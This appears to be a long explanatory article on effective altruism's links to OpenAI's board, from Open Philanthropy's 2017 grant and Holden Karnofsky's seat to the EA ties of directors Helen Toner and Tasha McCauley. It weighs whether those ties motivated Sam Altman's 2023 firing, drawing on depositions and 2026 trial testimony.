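# Effective altruism's ties to the OpenAI board and the backlash after Sam Altman's 2023 firing

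## How did a funder from effective altruism get a seat on OpenAI's board?

Effective altruism's connection with OpenAI's board began in March 2017, when a grantmaker with roots in the movement committed $30 million to OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, and the grantmaker's head, Holden Karnofsky, became a director. On 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Both lost their seats, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement for the affair.

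### The movement and its funder

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and a network of organisations built around that aim. Much of its thinking relies on comparing actions by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Karen Hao sharply criticises the movement in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, and describes how its founders turned this idea into a test for choosing problems. A problem should be large, more money or work should be able to help solve it, and few other people should be focused on it. William MacAskill, one of the founders, argued in 2018 that global health, factory farming and existential risk did unusually well on this test.

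An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Effective altruists usually count engineered or natural pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control among these risks. Expected-value reasoning gives such risks great weight even when they are improbable, because the loss would include all the future generations who would otherwise have lived. For those who took the danger from AI seriously, the few laboratories trying to build very capable systems were important because both the danger and the best chances to reduce it would arise there.

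Open Philanthropy grew out of this community. Karnofsky founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007 after leaving a hedge fund. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna. The partners later named the partnership Open Philanthropy. By Hao's account, it became an independent organisation only in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant. It is now called Coefficient Giving.

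Karnofsky was close to the movement but did not accept all of its philosophy. In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had many reservations about the ethical systems common among effective altruists and was pickier than MacAskill about which long-run causes deserved money. He doubted that most plans for improving the far future could work. He thought AI was one of the few problems big enough and near enough to act on.

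### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and to spread its benefits widely.

The founders soon decided that a charity could not pay for this. They concluded in early 2017 that the work would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a post rebutting a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk. According to a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), they and Musk agreed that summer to create a commercial arm, then fell out over his demand for majority ownership and absolute control. Musk left the board in February 2018. Both posts present OpenAI's side of a legal dispute, but Altman gave a similar account under oath when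 the case came to trial in 2026. He testified that the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

The charity's directors governed the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive even if investors objected. Their duty was to the charity's mission. A board seat therefore offered someone worried about existential risk a rare kind of power, because a director could vote on who ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories without owning any shares.

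Karnofsky's seat also carried a large share of the votes. Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. By that reconstruction, Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Musk left, Karnofsky was briefly one of four, and the other three (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) were all OpenAI founders. By March 2019 the board had grown to eight. Karnofsky was a director throughout the period in which the nonprofit acquired its commercial arm, so within two years the seat Open Philanthropy had obtained also carried a share of control over a business.

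### The March 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the deal in a public write-up, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures announced the grant in almost identical words. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and planned to push for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) wherever promising work existed, for close study of future policy problems, and for good basic research.

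OpenAI had made the first approach, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with this much larger proposal and openly treated the money as secondary, writing that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It knew of only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) with leading research and top researchers. It thought a close relationship with one of them would make safety work more respectable in the field and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it. It also expected to gain a better understanding of AI research and relationships with the people doing it.

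Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on its belief that its work on AI would matter most if transformative systems arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that studied risk without building AI. It described itself as willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect, which is a form of expected-value reasoning.

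Open Philanthropy also expressed reservations in the write-up. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed distributing AI as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy had disagreed, because safety might one day require a lab to keep a breakthrough secret. OpenAI's later statements had moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. But it warned that the two organizations started from different assumptions, and said it would not be surprised by later disputes. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. One question for those reviews was whether the partnership had led OpenAI to do anything differently.

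Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in two sentences at the end of its grant write-up. They matter because it had acknowledged earlier in the write-up that its high opinion of OpenAI and DeepMind rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, so their judgement was not independent, though OpenAI's later importance suggests that it was sound.

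### The dispute over what the money bought

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He argued that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money for the seat, and that the obvious candidate was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. People commonly called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had announced, but Hoffman inferred that a sum so small to OpenAI couldn't explain the deal. In his view, the two organisations were validating each other. In the comments, he predicted that a year later, someone deciding where to put resources for AI safety would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's grantees, hear no criticism from the other groups that it funded, and mistake this for a consensus that OpenAI was safe.

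One reader, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organisations, asked why a laboratory with famous founders and all the talent it wanted would need anyone's endorsement. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only so that it could turn others away. Another pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion had been pledged but was not necessarily in hand, so $30 million might still be a significant sum to it. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because the grant would then be helping to expand an organisation whose work he thought increased the danger. He therefore objected to the deal as a trade in reputation if the money was trivial, and as funding for faster AI development if it was substantial.

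A later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, answered the second half of the dilemma and defended the grant. It was posted under the name Dustin Moskovitz, and the details fit him. The commenter writes of making decisions with "Cari" and of having sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz mentions having invested in Vicarious since 2012. The defence therefore comes from one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, as its profile *Dustin Moskovitz* describes him and his wife, Cari. He had access that outsiders lacked, and had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before writing. He also had an obvious interest in the grant having been a good idea.

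Moskovitz thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit company, or that other early donors would have given more. He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down. He remembered Altman's offer of a board seat as more like a friendly invitation, which the funder was free to decline, than an attempt to close a deal.

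He is surely right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which had already been running for more than a year. But the grant could still have sped up AI. Money pays for experiments, and it lets a laboratory wait until it has impressive results before negotiating with a company like Microsoft. Moskovitz responded to this point by noting that OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on.

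Evidence published since then suggests that it could not. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If both totals lie near those limits, Open Philanthropy supplied a little over a fifth of all donations. Altman testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get his way, leaving OpenAI very little time before it ran out of cash. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what Musk had been giving. The grant probably mattered more to OpenAI in 2018 than either Hoffman's 3% or Moskovitz's billion would imply. It is harder to tell whether the grant also sped up the technology, because OpenAI, if short of donations, might have turned to investors a year earlier. Moskovitz sounded less settled in 2025, when he spoke to Stratechery about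 his early donations to OpenAI and his role as a board observer at Anthropic, a rival laboratory. He described a real tension between supporting safety and helping to create dangerous capabilities, and did not feel that he had resolved it.

Karnofsky himself defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast ten months before the firing. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called the question highly debatable. He saw the grant as a separate matter from OpenAI's overall record, because much of its purpose had been to take part in early decisions.

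What Karnofsky did on the board is mostly unknown. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance concerns with OpenAI's leaders and urged them to spend time on these issues. He added that legal constraints might limit what anyone could disclose, and that a single director's influence is hard to isolate. The test Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017 was whether OpenAI did anything concretely different, but neither man has publicly identified a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on the board.

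### Karnofsky's exit and the founding of Anthropic

Karnofsky's term ended in 2021 because of the family tie that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei both worked at OpenAI, and in late 2020 they left with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) attributes their departure partly to concern that OpenAI under Altman was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. According to Hao's *Gods and Demons*, Dario Amodei had also come to see Altman's conduct, including a lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, as immoral and dangerous in itself. TIME dates Anthropic's founding to 2021 and reports that its founders wanted a new governance structure from the start because they doubted that an ordinary company could be trusted to develop AI for the public's benefit.

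Before they left, some of them may have tried to remove Altman. The New York Times, citing three people familiar with the episode, reported in November 2023 that a senior scientist who went on to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to push Altman out, and gave up after failing. Willison reproduces the passage in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The description fits Dario Amodei. If the report is right, the researchers complained to a board that included his sister's partner, almost three years before the directors dismissed Altman.

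Loeber places Karnofsky's resignation from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, when his name disappeared from the list of directors on the company's website between October and November. The exact date is uncertain because OpenAI did not announce it at the time. Karnofsky said he resigned because of a potential conflict of interest, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start a competitor. The chronology supports that explanation, though he stayed on the board for most of a year after she left OpenAI.

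Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models, as Mathews and Goldman reported. His wife's position gives him a large financial stake in the company, a point discussed openly in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Anthropic did not exist when he took his OpenAI board seat in 2017, or for most of his term, so he did not take the seat to give Anthropic influence over OpenAI. His future brother-in-law was on OpenAI's staff when he joined the board.

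It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy had any continuing claim to the seat. Loeber treats the seat as permanent and infers that Karnofsky chose Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board that September, to succeed him. The 2017 write-up set a three-year term for the funding but did not specify one for the seat, and Karnofsky later said he had held it for "a few years". The payments were due to end in 2020, a year before he left. After he left, no director worked for Open Philanthropy.

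## Which directors in 2023 were linked to effective altruism, and how closely?

OpenAI's board had six members when it dismissed Altman. Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss him, and the other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. Published counts that month of directors with ties to effective altruism ranged from zero to three, largely because people defined "ties" differently.

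A director might have worked for an EA organisation, helped to govern one, or had their work funded by an EA funder. They might also call themselves an effective altruist, or only share the movement's fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can check records of jobs, trusteeships and grants, but identity depends mostly on what people say about themselves. Worry about AI risk is weak evidence of a tie, because many AI researchers share it without any connection to the movement.

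### Helen Toner

Toner came across effective altruism as a chemical engineering student at the University of Melbourne, where she graduated in 2014. *Helen Toner*, a machine-written wiki profile, also connects her with the movement's Melbourne chapter. She later worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, researching AI policy and recommending grants. In May 2017, two months after the OpenAI grant, she recommended $1.5 million for work on AI governance at the UCLA School of Law. In August she recommended $260,000 for a manuscript by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on the risks of advanced technology.

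She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese and working as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In January 2019 she became director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy, her former employer, had funded CSET's creation with a grant of $55 million over five years. CSET does policy research for government and is not part of the effective altruism movement, so this job tied her to the movement through funding. The grant period covered almost all of her time on OpenAI's board, so she still depended in part on Open Philanthropy's money while she was a director.

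When OpenAI (2021) announced Helen Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021, it described her as an expert on AI policy. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". OpenAI mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky, who was still a director. The Australian Financial Review reported in 2023 that Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, and the dates fit, since he left the board in autumn 2021. He could not have given her the seat alone, because the board chose its own new members. Altman said publicly that he was delighted to add her.

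OpenAI's lawyers tried to link Toner indirectly to a competitor, Anthropic, when they questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of the session. One lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's association with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had served with Toner for two years but had only "vague knowledge" of her link to Open Philanthropy. All these connections were real, but Toner had moved to CSET about two years before the Amodeis founded Anthropic, so her old job did not connect her to that company.

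It is harder to establish whether she considered herself an effective altruist. Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky* cited a post she published on an EA website in 2020, mockingly summarising it as advice on staying motivated when you feel responsible for all the world's problems. Someone who gives effective altruists advice on their own site is taking part in the movement. Her years at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are stronger evidence that she was linked to EA, even if she would reject the label.

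### Tasha McCauley

McCauley was a scientist at RAND, an American policy research institute, and a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics. She joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. In video testimony played to the jury, she recalled being "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she thought OpenAI had designed to resist investor pressure.

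How McCauley got her seat remains unclear. Loeber found her name in OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 but no account of who had proposed her. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote that he was also unsure in a passage preserved in *Tasha McCauley*, an index entry for his blog Astral Codex Ten. Karnofsky, one of the seven directors OpenAI listed at the end of 2018, may have suggested her, but so may Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or D'Angelo, who were also directors.

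McCauley's clearest tie was to Effective Ventures UK, a British charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was the legal home of several EA projects. She was a trustee when she voted to dismiss Altman, which made her one of the people legally responsible for how the charity was run. In November 2023 she also sat on GovAI's advisory board, as did Toner.

McCauley's tie was closer than Toner's in one respect, because she was helping to govern an EA charity while she served on OpenAI's board, whereas Toner had worked for an EA funder several years earlier. But McCauley's trusteeship in 2023 doesn't prove that she had the same connection when she joined OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI may have chosen her for other reasons, and she may have become more involved with the movement later.

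### Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever

The main evidence linking D'Angelo to effective altruism is his connection with Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The news site Semafor described this as part of D'Angelo's "deep ties" to effective altruism.

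*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an article published the day after Semafor's, checked that description. Its author asked several long-standing effective altruists, and none thought D'Angelo was one. The author also searched the Effective Altruism Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. The count is a crude measure of the directors' beliefs, but a man with deep ties to a small and talkative movement would probably have come up at least once. D'Angelo's seat on the board of Asana, which sells software for managing work, gave him no part in Moskovitz's philanthropy.

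Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had no known job, trusteeship or grant connecting him with the movement. He did share its belief that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and in 2023 he was helping to lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Semafor called his views "generally sympathetic to EA". The article that tested Semafor's claims objected that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines, yet nobody calls them sympathetic to EA. Sutskever also testified that he had not often interacted with either of the two EA-linked directors before the discussions that led to the firing.

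Signing a well-known statement on AI risk is also weak evidence of an alliance with effective altruism. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. D'Angelo and Sutskever both signed it, but so did Altman, the chief executive the board dismissed.

| Director | Worked for or governed an EA organisation | Work paid for by an EA funder | Called themselves an effective altruist | Concerned about AI risk |
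|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Yes, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy | Yes, through CSET | Unclear; OpenAI denied it | Yes |
| McCauley | Yes, Effective Ventures UK | Not known | Unclear; OpenAI denied it | Yes |
| D'Angelo | No known role | Not known | No sign of it; OpenAI denied it | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Sutskever | No known role | Not known | No sign of it; OpenAI denied it | Yes |

### Zero, two or three

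OpenAI gave the lowest count, zero, days before the firing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked about the directors for an article on the board's power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. A spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists," and added that the outside directors dealt with the EA community on AI safety or to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group. The reply is quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), which appears to reproduce VentureBeat's article.

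OpenAI's denial may have been accurate if the company meant only that no director used the label. OpenAI also admitted that the outside directors had dealings with the movement, but it described those dealings misleadingly. The phrase about an outsider's perspective might refer to McCauley's trusteeship, since charities often recruit trustees from outside their circles, but a trustee who shares legal responsibility for a movement's central charity is closely involved in that movement. OpenAI also had a motive to minimise the connection, because the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, had damaged the movement's reputation.

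VentureBeat listed D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as having ties to the movement, but gave no evidence specific to each of them. After the firing, Semafor counted the same three of the six directors and described Sutskever as sympathetic. Its count depends on treating D'Angelo's business relationship with a donor as the same kind of tie as McCauley's trusteeship and Toner's former jobs. Including Sutskever would require an even looser standard, under which opinions about AI are enough.

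Other counts considered only organisational ties and found two directors. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, a Fortune column published three days after the firing, Roberts (2023) quoted a description of "at least two" directors with ties, McCauley and Toner, and left open whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. The WIRED article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* also referred to two directors associated with effective altruism, and noted that they were the only women on the board.

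Two is the best-supported count of directors linked to effective altruism. Looser standards also give odd results when applied consistently. When Altman returned, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* over whether a title could fairly say that effective altruists were out. One objected that this was clear only if it meant people who explicitly identified with the community. The title's writer changed it after learning that Larry Summers, the economist who had just joined the new board, liked effective altruism. Sutskever had lost his seat along with Toner and McCauley, so by a standard that includes sympathisers, the movement had lost three directors and gained one.

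### How much two votes could do

Toner and McCauley's votes carried more weight in November 2023 than in January because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Nobody had replaced the three directors who left: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman whom OpenAI had appointed for his knowledge of public policy (OpenAI, 2021).

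OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting. As the board shrank, the number of votes needed for a majority fell from five to four.

| Directors on the board | Votes needed for a majority | EA-linked share of the board | EA-linked share of the votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 22% | 40% |
| 8 | 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 7 | 4 | 29% | 50% |
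| 6 | 4 | 33% | 50% |

The four directors who dismissed Altman would have had a majority on a board of seven, but would have been one vote short on a board of eight or nine. To block the dismissal, at least two of the three departing directors would have had to stay and vote for Altman.

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He attributed this change in the board's makeup to a rapid series of departures, but could not remember exactly who had left or why. His description suggests that he had counted the departing directors as Altman's friends, which may not be true of all of them. California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI portrayed Zilis at the 2026 trial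 as an ally of Musk who had continued to serve his interests from inside the company.

Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to support it, so Toner and McCauley, the EA-linked directors, needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever, whose ties to the movement were thin or nonexistent. Any one of the four could therefore have prevented the dismissal by refusing to join it.

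Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that if Altman had forced Toner out that autumn, he would have gained a temporary majority and could have used it to appoint a friendly replacement and then more allies. Toner's departure would have left five directors, so a majority would have required three votes. Altman and Brockman had two and would have needed a third, most plausibly Sutskever's. If Sutskever had instead voted with the other two directors, the board could still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two, with McCauley as the only EA-linked director among the three. Sutskever testified that he had, at least at one point, supported removing Toner or asking her to leave.

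## Did effective altruism cause the firing?

The public evidence does not support the idea that effective altruists planned Altman's dismissal. The case against him came mainly from Sutskever and other OpenAI executives, and the directors said they fired him because they could not trust what he told them. But Toner and McCauley's votes were necessary, and the directors' fears about advanced AI probably made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they thought was dishonest.

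### From Sutskever's memo to Altman's return

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever went to Toner with concerns about how Altman was managing the company. He was soon discussing them with all three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo), who did not work for OpenAI. They asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, OpenAI's president.

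In April 2026, The New Yorker described about 70 pages of messages and documents that Sutskever had compiled with colleagues, probably counting both memos. The 52-page figure comes from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition and covers only the memo about Altman. Musk's lawyers had not yet obtained the memo about Brockman.

On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, instead of taking Altman back. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there (Fortune, 2023).

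On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter. At the 2026 trial, he said he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman under pressure from staff and investors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an independent investigation, as Semafor reported.

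### The evidence against an EA motive

Sutskever and Murati assembled the case against Altman, and neither was one of the directors with ties to effective altruism. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and by the time he wrote the memo he thought the board should fire him. He testified that it was most likely D'Angelo who requested the memo, by asking whether he had screenshots, though he allowed that all three independent directors might have asked together. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who soon stopped supporting the board. She testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that she had wanted Altman back, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

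Sutskever also complained that Altman had been too soft on Dario Amodei, which fits badly with a plot on behalf of Anthropic. He criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

The memo is better evidence of who wanted Altman removed than of his conduct, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and did not check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. He testified that doing so "didn't occur" to him and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. He also thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

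Murati has since said under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode that Sutskever described in his memo. Her testimony gives a first-hand account of it but does not add a second witness, because Sutskever had heard the story from her.

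Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons for their votes. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Robertson and colleagues reported one example, in which she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman did not want to help the board do its job.

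McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from OpenAI's senior leaders. Piedmont Exedra reported that she testified the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. She also said they had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

Both women had reason to play down any ideological motive because it would have made the firing look less responsible. But Toner's explanation has changed little. After leaving the board in 2023, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). In a 2024 interview, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

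People with different loyalties had similar complaints about Altman. Murati testified that he undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, said that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about receiving no notice of ChatGPT's release. She also had doubts about Altman's candour, including over a proposed energy deal with Helion, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she had an interest in his case, but that interest was unrelated to effective altruism. Altman rejected the accusations and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

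WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the independent investigation, also concluded that the firing followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. Taylor and Summers chose the firm and oversaw the investigation (OpenAI, 2023). The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of their findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

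WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But it found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not publish a full report, and Zilis complained at the trial that the investigators had not shared what really happened with the public. The company also had a commercial reason to assure customers that the dispute was not about the safety of its products. But it had little reason to protect the directors it had just replaced, and blaming their ideology would have been a convenient way to defend Altman. The finding that they had described their reasons accurately therefore deserves some weight.

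No court has ruled on whether effective altruism caused the firing. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury found that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Jurors heard days of testimony about Altman's honesty, but they did not decide why the directors had dismissed him or whether they had been right to do so.

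### The evidence for an EA motive

The best evidence that Toner judged OpenAI by a standard common in effective altruism comes from *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper she and several colleagues published through CSET in October 2023. The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if the sender fails to follow through. For example, a company's promise to be careful is more believable when being careful loses it money.

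Toner and her co-authors used Anthropic as an example. It had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company put out a similarly capable product, which they argued showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". ChatGPT's release seemed to them to have encouraged such corner-cutting. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

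Altman objected to the paper in an email that Futurism quoted from The New York Times. He reprimanded Toner for putting OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating it, and wrote that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". Sutskever, who remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board.

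The paper shows that Toner thought a competitor had behaved more responsibly in at least one respect, but not that she wanted Altman dismissed for that. Sutskever had been considering removing him long before it appeared. The quarrel that followed may have mattered more than the paper. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a New Yorker report, based on one source, that Altman had tried to force Toner out by setting directors against each other. If so, he gave the board another reason to distrust him and gave Toner a personal reason to oppose him, because her seat was at risk.

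After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission, and said she had put it even more directly than he did. Her remark seems more damaging at first, because many people would find it alarming for a director to accept the destruction of her own company.

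OpenAI's mission was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the directors owed their duty to the charity pursuing it. A director could believe that a badly run AI company was worse than none without being an effective altruist. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, though he was sure that November 2023 was not such a case. Toner's remark shows how far she was prepared to go once the crisis had begun, but it isn't evidence that she had wanted to destroy the company from the start. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

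### The call with Anthropic

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a company whose founders had close ties to effective altruism's main AI funder. Sutskever testified that the proposal came up on the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday 18 November. As he recalled, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive.

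Toner publicly disputed this after the deposition came out. In a post that Marketing AI Institute reproduced, she denied making the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's memory that the other directors had supported a merger. The same article says Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested it, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

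At the trial, she neither endorsed nor rejected the merger, calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). Lopatto also reported that the board had discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She could have been willing to consider a merger without supporting one, and Sutskever, who disliked the idea, may have overestimated her enthusiasm. The two accounts still conflict about the other directors, and the published testimony does not show which is right.

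Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to link interest in Anthropic on Toner's part to Toner's past connections. She took Sutskever through the links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. She then turned immediately to Toner's paper, and later to the merger call. The order suggested that Toner had praised Anthropic, and considered handing OpenAI to it, out of loyalty to people she knew through effective altruism.

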